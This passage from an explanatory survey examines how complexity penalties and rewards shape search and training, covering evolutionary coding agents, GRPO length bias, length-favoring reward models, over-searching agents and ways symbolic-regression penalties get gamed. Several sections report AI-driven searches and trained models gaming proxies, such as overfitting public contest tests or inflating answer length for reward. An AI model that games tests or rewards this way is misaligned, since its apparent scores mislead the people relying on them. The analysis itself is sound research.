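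Chance may also have contributed to the drop to 0.813 in the table. The researchers tested two mathematically identical implementations of the equal-weight reward. When Llama started without learning from examples, one run had a simplicity score of 0.937 and 39 valid flowcharts out of 105, while the other had a score of 0.885 and 88 valid flowcharts. Giving simplicity more weight from that starting point produced a score of 0.929, between the two. The drop to 0.813 is larger than the gap between the two identical rewards, but attributing it to the weights would take several runs with each reward.

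Under the weights that emphasize simplicity, Llama's valid flowcharts from the equal-weight run average a reward of 0.86, while those from the run trained with the simplicity weights average only 0.78. The reward formula therefore gives the worse flowcharts a lower score, but training failed to find outputs that would have scored higher, so raising the weight on simplicity further might not have helped.

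Something similar happened when Rombach and colleagues removed the penalty for invalid flowcharts. Qwen began producing nearly the same small flowchart for every description, which explains its high simplicity score. They say this happened because the reward didn't protect variety. But if invalid flowcharts count as zero, this model averages about 0.75 on the test descriptions, while the model trained with the penalty averages about 0.76. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that the repeated flowchart wasn't the best way to earn the reward, even without the penalty.

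## Do language models rewarded by a score also over-elaborate?

Language models now write many of the candidates in a model search, and developers also use scores to train language models. Both processes can produce unnecessary code or overly long answers. The reward causes some of this excess, and the rest comes from the training algorithm or from a language model's tendency to add more than it removes.

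### Programs that a language model rewrites

Evolutionary coding systems replace the random edits of genetic programming with edits by a language model. The model receives a program, its score and some earlier attempts, and writes a changed version, which the system runs and scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of these systems. The runs used four open-source frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks, and each lasted 100 rounds. Six of the tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from programming contests.

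On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants as the starting program. On the contest problems, neither count changed much. This may be partly because the contest runs started from much larger programs, so the same number of added lines would be a smaller percentage increase.

This growth is small compared with Langdon's million-node trees, but the best mathematical program was typically only six edits from the starting program. That is roughly 5% growth per edit, which would double a program's length in about 15 edits.

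Some of the added code was probably useful, since a simple starting program may need more parts to score well. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to label every edit with one or more of nine types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type, but other types raised the score more often. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library as for other edits, though only 104 edits did so. The odds ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the code more efficient and 1.55 for those that replaced a core algorithm.

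Removing code sometimes helped too. In one run, the model deleted the final phase of a program that places points in a triangle, and the score rose by 0.067. The same edit also changed several numerical settings, so the deletion may not account for all of the gain.

A tuning experiment gives better evidence that later changes were often unnecessary. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed, and searched for better numerical settings using 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 scored at least as well. In one case, the run finished at 0.521 while the tuned earlier program reached 0.886. But the final programs might also have improved with tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that their extra structure was useless.

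In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the language model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. At this rate, much of the effort goes into code that the search has already tried, although restoring a line can be a sensible way to undo a bad deletion. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what it has deleted.

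The contest problems also show that a program can overfit without getting longer. When the researchers rescored the programs on the contests' private tests, two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve framework lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests even though its public score rose. A limit on program length would probably not have prevented this.

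### Does the score or the language model make the code longer?

A language model can make programs longer even without selection, by adding more code than it removes, whereas crossover alone leaves their average size unchanged.

van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, looked for patterns of growth in three tasks: minimizing unknown mathematical functions, packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding short routes through a set of cities. They studied several versions of two evolutionary systems, LLaMEA and EoH, using OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The researchers measured code size in tokens, which here are the individual names, numbers and symbols in the code.

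Programs tended to grow as the systems repeatedly prompted the models, especially with LLaMEA and GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on the first two tasks and worse on the route-finding task. These are correlations, so they don't show that shortening a route-finding program would improve it. In the LLaMEA runs on that task, the search found a nearly optimal program within the first 20 evaluations and never improved on it, so later programs could be more complex but had little room to score better.

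The EoH runs on the same task give the clearest hint that the language model's own tendency to lengthen code matters. The code grew steadily, but no measured feature of the programs, including their size, correlated strongly with their score. The model's tendency would explain this, but so might very weak selection, as in Langdon and Banzhaf's long runs. Comparing the length of each new program with its parent's before selection could separate the two causes. If the new programs are already longer on average, the language model causes at least some of the growth.

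The language models also had recognizably different coding styles. With GPT-4-Turbo, more deeply nested programs tended to score better on the function-minimizing task, while with GPT-4o they tended to score worse. Because of these differences, van Stein and colleagues suggest using several language models in one search. All the models they tested are now old, so current ones may add code at a different rate.

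### Elaborate agents that lose to a vote

Language models can also design agents, in which case the program is a "scaffold" that calls a language model several times and combines the results, for example by prompting for an answer, a critique and a revision. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares automatically designed scaffolds with a simple one written by hand, which sends a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

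The task was competition mathematics, and the simple vote performed best on the test questions. The automatically designed scaffolds were more than 10% less accurate on the test questions than on the questions used to choose them. The vote's accuracy fell by only about 5%, possibly because the test questions were harder.

A search that picks the highest scorer partly picks for luck, which can explain a drop of this size. The searches typically judged each scaffold on about 100 questions, because every evaluation costs money. Suppose a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The highest scorer would get about 61% on average, then fall back to 50% on new questions. Because the problem here is a noisy reward, more test questions would help more than a penalty on the scaffold's size.

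The search systems themselves may be more elaborate than necessary. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve and a much simpler method on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simpler method prompts a language model for a batch of programs, then prompts it for more, showing it a random selection of those that ran. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems.

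Agents that work on ordinary software projects also aren't penalized for unnecessary code if they stop when the tests pass. Tests check what the code does, so an unused function doesn't make them fail. However, EvoTrace and the other experiments above used small, self-contained programs, so their growth rates may not apply to large projects that people also edit.

### Choosing the simplest program that predicts well

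Scientists also use these systems to find programs that model behavior, and they want to read these programs as well as run them. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, to model how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors (*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, 2026).

The data came from games of up to 300 rounds against 15 computer opponents with exploitable habits. People made 129,087 choices, and each of four language models made 90,000. AlphaEvolve searched for short programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. It rewarded programs for predicting well on data not used to fit them and for low Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard code is to write and understand.

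To calculate Halstead effort, one counts the operators in a program, such as + and ×, and the operands, such as variables and numbers. If there are N₁ operators and N₂ operands in total, of which η₁ and η₂ are distinct, then

- volume V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂),
- difficulty D = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂),
- effort E = D × V.

The formulas from earlier show how sharply it rises:

| Formula | Operators, total and distinct | Operands, total and distinct | Volume | Difficulty | Effort |
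|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2x + x − x | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 16.3 | 3 | 48.8 |

Adding the useless terms multiplies the effort by about 20 but only raises the number of nodes from three to seven. Repeating code also raises the effort sharply. Doubling a program's length without new symbols doubles both its volume and its difficulty, so its effort quadruples.

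BIC would not have helped here. AlphaEvolve's programs all had the same number of adjustable parameters and the same amount of data, so BIC would have given every program the same penalty.

The search returned a Pareto front with many programs that predicted about equally well but differed greatly in complexity. Wang and colleagues chose the program with the lowest effort among those whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. The score is a normalized likelihood, which is 1/3 for a program that guesses at random.

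A difference of 0.005 in the score can represent a lot of evidence. If the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual moves, a fall from 0.450 to 0.445 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.011 nats per move, or about 500 nats over the roughly 45,000 moves held back to evaluate each language model's programs. Under a description-length criterion, an improvement of that size would justify a good deal of extra code. The tolerance also stays the same however much data there is, so the rule favors readability even when the data clearly support a more complex program.

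The researchers' main conclusion depends on this choice. The selected program for human players predicts the opponent's next move from three numbers, which record how often the opponent has played each option. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash use nine numbers, because they also take the opponent's previous move into account, and the program for GPT-5.1 uses 27. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference is why these language models won more often than people. Without a preference for simplicity, a program might have a larger table than it needs, and comparing table sizes would mean little. But each table size comes from one program chosen with one tolerance, and another tolerance might have selected programs with different tables.

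Some of the selected programs still use many adjustable parameters. AlphaEvolve allowed up to ten, and the programs for people and both Gemini models use all ten. Halstead effort penalizes a parameter only through the code that uses it, so the limit of ten, rather than the penalty, probably kept the number down.

### Removing parameters that do no work

Another system for modeling behavior looks for redundant parameters directly. DisCo, which Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) present in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, uses the language model Qwen2.5-32B to write models of how people plan, learn and remember. A component called the Validator rejects models that break basic rules, for example by using a person's choice to predict that same choice. Another, the Cleaner, periodically looks for two signs of redundancy:

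- Two parameters rise and fall together so closely across people that they may be measuring the same thing.
- A parameter has almost the same value for everyone, so it says nothing about how people differ.

The Cleaner then prompts the language model to remove or merge those parameters. DisCo keeps the simpler version if its BIC is about as good as the previous version's.

BIC is also the search's reward, and Kwon and colleagues compute it on the half of each person's trials that they didn't use for fitting. This penalizes useless parameters more heavily than usual, because such parameters tend to worsen the fit to new data even before BIC adds its penalty.

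To see what each component contributed, the researchers switched them on and off in the planning task, starting from two established psychological models. The table gives the average BIC over five runs, with the standard deviation. A lower BIC is better, as long as the model obeys the rules.

| Starting model | Validator | With Cleaner | Without Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | On | 221.2 ± 1.8 | 218.1 ± 3.2 |
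| Hybrid | On | 221.3 ± 2.8 | 222.3 ± 4.1 |
| Model-free | Off | 199.4 ± 38.1 | 158.4 ± 65.5 |
| Hybrid | Off | 195.1 ± 33.3 | 224.5 ± 3.5 |

With the Validator on, the Cleaner hardly changes the average. Kwon and colleagues argue that it mainly makes the search more stable. Three of the four rows show less variation with it, but in the last row the variation is almost ten times larger. The very low scores without the Validator aren't a success, since some of the models behind them broke the rules. BIC may already remove most useless parameters, so the Cleaner has few left to remove. Counting parameters before and after cleaning would test this more directly than BIC does.

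Asking for simplicity made little difference. When the researchers deleted the instruction to be parsimonious from the prompt, the average BIC rose from 221.2 to 224.6, which is within the normal variation between runs.

The starting point mattered more. In the learning task, searches that began with an almost empty model reached a better average BIC (70.6) than searches that began with the standard psychological model (74.5). The memory task showed the same pattern (52.0 against 56.0). The searches that began with the standard model may have had trouble removing parts they inherited. In the planning task, however, the almost empty start did much worse (240.5 against about 221), so a good existing model can be worth its extra parts.

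### Reward models that liked length

Early reward models, trained on human preferences, strongly favored long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a small model, Llama-7B, with three sets of preference data: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations).

To separate length from quality, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. Simulated human judges then compared each trained model's answers with its answers from before this training.

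| Data | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

(For a language model, a token is a word or part of a word.)

The 2% figure is rough because few of the WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it. The share was 15% in a version of the training that kept the model closer to its original behavior. Even so, a reward based only on length did almost as well as one trained on human preferences.

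Answer length doesn't seem to fully explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the standard model. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length while staying close to the original model encouraged more descriptive answers.

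Much of the extra length on WebGPT seems to have been unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as much as the longer ones. On the other two data sets, the same change made the answers significantly worse.

Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward worked badly. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed and the reward did not increase at all. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with the standard model's answers.

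The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward model. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little about these answers apart from their length.

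### An algorithm that protects long wrong answers

Answers can also grow when the reward has nothing to do with length. In training on mathematics, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

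Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out a flaw in how GRPO does this. It divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length, so every token in a long answer gets a weaker push. Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
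|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. Among correct answers, it encourages each token of the short one ten times as strongly.

In this example the effects cancel because correct and wrong answers are equally common at each length. They stop canceling when the model can detect that an answer is going badly. Once a line of reasoning has gone wrong, ending it after 100 tokens brings a larger penalty per token than continuing to 1,000. This happens more often on harder questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets increase answer length until the model can solve most of the questions.

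Experiments support the idea that wrong answers cause the extra length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and wrong answers usually balance well enough in GRPO to keep the length bias minor, but the bias is more serious in the related algorithm GSPO.

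Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. It stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and preserved the model's reasoning performance. They also found division by length in every popular open-source version of PPO they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every piece of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

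Based on this finding, Liu and colleagues argue that the algorithm may have caused some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully, and longer reasoning can help on hard problems.

By late 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) listed Dr. GRPO among the standard fixes. Another fix, DAPO, gives every token in the group the same weight, so a wrong 1,000-token answer receives ten times the total penalty of a wrong 100-token answer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both as only partial solutions and proposes learning the token weights during training.

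### Penalizing length in GRPO

A developer might try to discourage over-elaboration by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. In GRPO, this can backfire when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, as *EFRame* (2025) points out. Their rewards then differ only because of length, so length alone determines their advantages.

Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04. The average is −0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the shortest answer has an advantage of +1.34, which is more than a correct answer received in the earlier example. Training would encourage the model to give short wrong answers to questions it can't solve.

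Making the penalty smaller wouldn't help. With a penalty of 0.000001 per token, the rewards would be a hundred times closer together, but their standard deviation would also be a hundred times smaller, so the advantages would stay the same. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would make the size of the penalty matter again. A developer could also apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the group has no effect on training. *EFRame* avoided the problem by using simple right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

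### Charging only for unnecessary searches

Language models that can search for information similarly learn to search more than they need to. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained such a model with a reward only for correct answers. Within 50 training steps, it was searching on almost every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. The reward caused this because searching often helped and was never penalized.

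A fixed penalty for searching also failed. The model stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty also does not adjust as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The SAAS method instead estimates how many searches each question needs as training goes on. For every question, the model produces one group of answers without searching and another with searching allowed. The charge then depends on the results:

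- If at least two answers in the group without searching are correct, every search costs a fixed amount.
- If none of those answers are correct but some in the other group are, the model pays only for searches beyond the fewest that any correct answer used.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

For example, if the correct answer with the fewest searches used two, another correct answer that used five would be penalized for the extra three. The penalty applies only to correct answers, so the model can't gain by giving up early. It also starts only after accuracy has stopped improving, which gives the model time to learn how to search.

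Tang and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of questions with two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The table compares it with two other trained search agents.

| Method | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: searches per question | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
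| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the smaller model, SAAS was the most accurate and used the fewest searches. With the larger model, it used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG but was slightly less accurate. On one dataset, Natural Questions, SAAS scored 8 to 9 percentage points below HiPRAG with both models, a much larger loss than the averages show.

The timing of the penalty mattered. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the start of training, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, although it searched only slightly less, 0.95 times per question. Accuracy was 42.8% when they estimated the need for searches only once, before training. Poli and McPhee's method for genetic programming recalculates its penalty during the run for a similar reason.

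The estimate of how many searches a question needs can still be wrong because it comes from a small group of answers. One lucky guess after a single search is enough to make a second search look unnecessary. Requiring two correct answers before treating a question as answerable without searching gives some protection. When the researchers required only one, accuracy fell to 43.1%. Questions that do need searching lack this protection because a single correct answer sets the minimum number of searches.

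## Can a complexity penalty be gamed?

A complexity penalty is also a proxy, because it counts things such as nodes, parameters, tokens or searches in place of the simplicity a designer wants. A search can game the penalty without any intent, by keeping candidates that score as small but are complicated in ways the penalty doesn't count.

### One function, several sizes

The number of parts in a formula depends on which functions the language includes. The formula tan(x) has two nodes, while the equivalent sin(x)/cos(x) has five. The symbolic-regression task in *FrontierCS* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems, allows sine and cosine but not tangent. Its complexity measure adds 2 for each operator with two inputs and 1 for each operator with one, so tangent written as sin(x)/cos(x) has a complexity of 4. Allowing tangent as an operator would reduce that to 1 without making the function any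 simpler.

Two reasonable complexity measures can also rank formulas in opposite orders. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) assigns a complexity of 1 to a constant and 2 to a variable. A sum's complexity is the total of its parts' complexities, and a product or quotient's is one more than the product of its parts' complexities. Squaring an expression squares its complexity, taking its square root cubes it, and applying a sine, tangent or exponential changes it from c to 2^c.

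| Formula | Nodes | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|
| tan(x) | 2 | 4 |
| e^(sin √x) | 4 | 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ |
| sin(x)/cos(x) | 5 | 17 |
| 7x² + 3x + 5 | 10 | 9 |

By node count, e^(sin √x) is simpler than the quadratic. By the recursive measure it is vastly more complex, which is probably closer to how a reader would see it. If the aim is speed, the right penalty for each function depends on the hardware. *SymbolNet* (2024) notes that a tangent might take many more clock cycles than a sine on a programmable chip, but the same number if the chip looks both up in a table.

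The way a formula is written affects its operation count, even when the operators are fixed. For example, x(a + bx) has three operations, while the equivalent ax + bx² has four. *AutoSINDy* (2026) expands every formula algebraically before counting, because otherwise the comparison would favor PySR, which can return factored forms. But the choice of standard form also affects the ranking, since expanding (1 + x)¹⁰ raises its count from two operations to 28.

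### Why the invariance theorem gives little help

There is a theoretical answer to the problem of language. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a programming language U. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, applies to any two languages U and V that can each run every possible program. It states that there is a constant c, which depends on the languages but not on x, such that

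|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because we can turn the shortest program for x in V into a program for x in U by putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings, but scientific formulas are short. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands. In the cosmology search described earlier, the winning formula beat the standard equation by 7.12 nats, or about 10 bits. A disagreement of even 100 bits between languages could easily reverse that result.

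*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains that a contrived language can make any chosen model look simple. Suppose that in language V, the program "0" prints the ninth-degree polynomial that passes through the ten measurements of y = 2x, and every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary program in U. The polynomial then takes one bit to describe, and everything else takes just one bit more than in U. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls this dependence on the language a fundamental problem for short sequences.

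### Hiding size behind a name

A designer normally fixes the language before the search starts, so the search can't tailor it to a particular model. It could if it were able to define new operators. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026) describes a system that can store a useful expression under a name and reuse it. If a name counted as one node, the system could reduce a formula's node count just by naming its pieces.

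The system prevents this by replacing each name with its full contents before measuring complexity. It then adds up the number of nodes, the depth of the tree, 2 for each fitted parameter and 1.5 for each nonlinear operator. The rule is a precaution and isn't evidence that searches hide size this way in practice. It also counts a repeated expression in full each time, even though a reader has to understand it only once. If a formula uses a seven-node expression three times, the three copies contribute 21 nodes. Counting the definition once and each use as one node would give 10.

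Library functions leave a similar gap. *MOT-SR* (2026) lets a language model write equations as Python functions, with no fixed list of permitted operations, and measures their complexity by counting the nodes in the code's syntax tree. It acknowledges that a call to a library's sine function can add more nodes than basic arithmetic of similar mathematical complexity. By the same count, a call to a long numerical routine would add no more nodes than a call to sine with the same inputs. Converting each candidate to a mathematical tree would bring the measure closer to the usual one, but would add a step for every candidate.

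### A whole data set in one number

Complexity can also hide in the digits of a constant. In 2018, Steven Piantadosi published an equation with a single parameter that can match any set of points to a chosen precision, provided the x values are whole numbers and the y values lie between 0 and 1. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains how a related formula works:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α).

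Here τ is the number of bits stored for each point and α is the parameter. The formula has eleven nodes no matter how many points it stores. With suitable values of α, it produces drawings of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small color images of 3,072 numbers each.

A simpler version of the method stores 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 in a single number, using two bits for each. Their binary digits are 10, 01 and 11, which are joined after a binary point to make 0.100111, or 0.609375 in decimal. The first two bits give the first value. Multiplying the number by 4 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.4375, whose first two bits give the second value. Repeating this step leaves 0.75, the third value. With τ bits per value, each value is recovered with an error of less than 1/2^τ.

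Storing ten points in one parameter at 8 bits each takes 80 bits, or about 24 decimal digits. A thousand points take about 2,400 digits. The parameter count is 1 in both cases, but the description length grows with the number of digits.

The difference determines which model scores best on the ten measurements of y = 2x. Dividing the readings by 32 puts them between 0 and 1, and 8 bits then store each one to within 0.125 in the original units.

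| Model | Free parameters | χ² | AIC | BIC | Description length, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + x | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Readings stored in α | 1 | under 0.4 | under 2.4 | under 2.7 | over 50 |

AIC and BIC both score the stored readings better than the true law. Description length easily rules them out, because even one bit per reading would take 6.9 nats, more than the true law and its errors take together.

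On such a small data set, α fits in an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number. With about five bits per reading, χ² is still only 1.3. A standard fitting routine would be unlikely to find the right α, because a tiny change in it scrambles the later predictions. Boué constructs α directly from the data, and a language model that writes its own fitting code could in principle do the same. The resulting formula is useless for predicting new readings, because α encodes only the readings used to construct it.

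Less extreme versions are more likely to turn up in a search. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* warns that a formula with few parameters can fit well through a finely tuned cancellation or a near-pole, where a denominator almost reaches zero. For example, the term 0.0009/(x − 4.999) can correct for one high reading at x = 5 by adding 0.9 there, while changing the values at the other nine positions by less than 0.001. Changing 4.999 to 4.998 halves the correction, so the constant has to be precise, and a parameter count doesn't measure that precision.

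### Short formulas that fail outside the data

A formula that is truly small can also be the wrong one. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (Fall and Gaba, 2026) studies "Pareto impostors", which are formulas on a Pareto front that fit the data about as well as another formula on the front but predict far worse outside the data's range.

Their main example uses 50 noisy points from the quadratic −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x², with x between −2 and 2. They ran PySR on these points and tested its formulas between x = 3 and x = 5. A negative R² means the formula predicts the test values worse than a constant equal to their average.

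| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error on the data | R² on the data | R² between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.579 | 1 | 0.0557 | 0.00 | −12.6 |
| exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 6 | 0.0102 | 0.82 | −43.1 |
| sin(0.167x + 0.608)(x − 3.148) | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Fall and Gaba report that PySR selected the exponential by default. It is the shorter formula, but it grows much too fast outside the range of the data. The longer formula isn't the true law either. The true law is a quadratic that needs only nine nodes, yet no polynomial reached the Pareto front.

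This is a weak example of an impostor, because the two fits aren't close. The exponential's error is more than seven times the longer formula's. With 50 points, that difference adds about 50 nats to the exponential's description length, the score Fall and Gaba use, while the longer formula's four extra nodes and one extra constant add about 12 to its own. The longer formula would therefore have had the better score. PySR's usual rule should also have excluded the exponential, whose error is well over 1.5 times the lowest. Fall and Gaba list that rule among their settings, so the reported choice is hard to explain.

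The researchers then ran PySR five times on each of 20 formulas with one input. In 22 of the 100 runs, the front held both a formula with R² below −10 outside the data and one with R² above 0.5. They had designed this benchmark to include such cases, but the count was higher on formulas from SRBench, at 49 of 100. The two formulas didn't have to fit equally well to be counted, however. The bad one could be a constant, like the one in the table with an R² of −12.6. The counts show that picking from a front is risky, but they probably overstate how often a bad formula looks as good as a good one.

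Fall and Gaba propose reranking the front by how well each formula matches the trend at the edges of the data:

1. Fit a quadratic to the ten points nearest each end, and estimate the slope and curvature there.
2. Resample those points 200 times to estimate the uncertainty of each value.
3. For each formula, divide its differences from these slopes and curvatures by their uncertainties, then square and add the results.
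4. Discard formulas whose total exceeds 9.49. Among the rest, choose the simplest one that no other beats on both this total and the fit.
5. Keep PySR's choice if no formula passes, or if the new choice has more than ten times its error.

In the main example, the estimated curvature at x = 2 is −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The exponential's curvature of 0.86 is within one standard deviation of that estimate, although Fall and Gaba call it inconsistent with the data. Ten points at the edge constrain the curvature too weakly to reject the exponential's value.

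On the researchers' own benchmark, reranking raised the share of choices with R² above 0.5 outside the data from 14% to 34%. Choosing by description length reached 35% without using the edges, and a weighted combination of the two reached 39%. On SRBench, reranking made no overall difference: 60% of choices passed with or without it. It beat PySR's choice on seven formulas, tied on three and lost on ten. The method also had no advantage on formulas with two or three inputs.

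### Equal fit, equal size, different meaning

Some models differ in meaning but not in fit or size, like the two circuits described earlier that have the same impedance. Suppose a person's response time is the sum of the time taken to perceive a signal and the time taken to decide what to do. The two times are random and independent, and their distributions belong to the same family. In one model, perceiving takes 400 milliseconds on average and deciding takes 200. In the other, the averages are reversed. Both models have the same number of parts and parameters and predict exactly the same distribution of response times, so neither a size penalty nor any number of further response times can tell them apart.

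In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) point out that automated searches can generate distinct programs that produce identical behavior. They suggest requiring models to predict brain recordings as well as choices, since many models make predictions about hidden quantities that such recordings can test. In the example, a recording that showed when perception ended would distinguish between the models.

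Another option is to run an experiment for which the models make different predictions. If a fainter signal doubles the perceiving time but doesn't change the deciding time, the first model predicts an average response of 1,000 milliseconds and the second predicts 800. Jagadish and colleagues caution that a search for such experiments may drift toward edge cases where the models differ but scientists learn little.

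### Making a measure harder to game

When a complexity penalty counts the precision of constants, a formula that hides data in a constant receives a large penalty. Counting precision also seems to help with ordinary overfitted formulas. In the comparison by Soltani and colleagues described earlier, description length ranked the true formula about fifth on average, BIC sixth and AIC ninth, while training error ranked it about 62nd. The lead over BIC is small, and none of the competing formulas was built to exploit a parameter count, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate hiding.

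A modeller can measure what a part of a model contributes, however compactly it is written, by removing it, refitting the model and predicting held-out data. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* relies on this test because a good in-sample fit may not survive refitting. The test needs held-out data because deleting α from the one-parameter formula would ruin its fit to the training data, which would make α look necessary. But α can't contain the digits of a reading that was left out of the fitting, so the formula's prediction for that reading is arbitrary.

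A designer who needs a formula to extrapolate should hold out the readings at one end of the range, because held-out points from the same range as the training data won't reveal a formula that fails only beyond it. Keeping one such check out of the reward also helps, because the search can't adapt to a score that never influences it. That protection weakens if the designer reruns the search until a model passes, since the check then also selects models that pass by luck.

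## What does a preference for simplicity cost in expressivity?

Expressivity is the range of behaviors that a class of models can represent. A complexity penalty does not remove any model from the class, but it may cause the search to reject a component that describes something real, or to never reach a good model because every route to it passes through larger ones.

### Real components that miss the threshold

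The earlier example with 1,000 data points and 100 useless terms counted only false additions. Suppose one more candidate is real, with a coefficient √5, or 2.24, times its standard error. Adding it raises twice the log-likelihood by 6 on average, of which 5 comes from the real effect and 1 from fitting noise. (Statisticians call this a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality 5.) The chance of missing the component works out as follows:

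1. The rise equals (2.24 + z)², where z is noise from a standard normal distribution.
2. A rule with threshold t misses the component if 2.24 + z lies between −√t and √t.
3. For AIC, √2 is 1.41, so z has to lie between −3.65 and −0.82. The probability is 21%.
4. For BIC, √6.91 is 2.63, so z has to lie between −4.86 and 0.39. The probability is 65%.
5. With the extra charge for naming one of 100 terms, √16.12 is 4.01, so z has to lie between −6.25 and 1.78. The probability is 96%.

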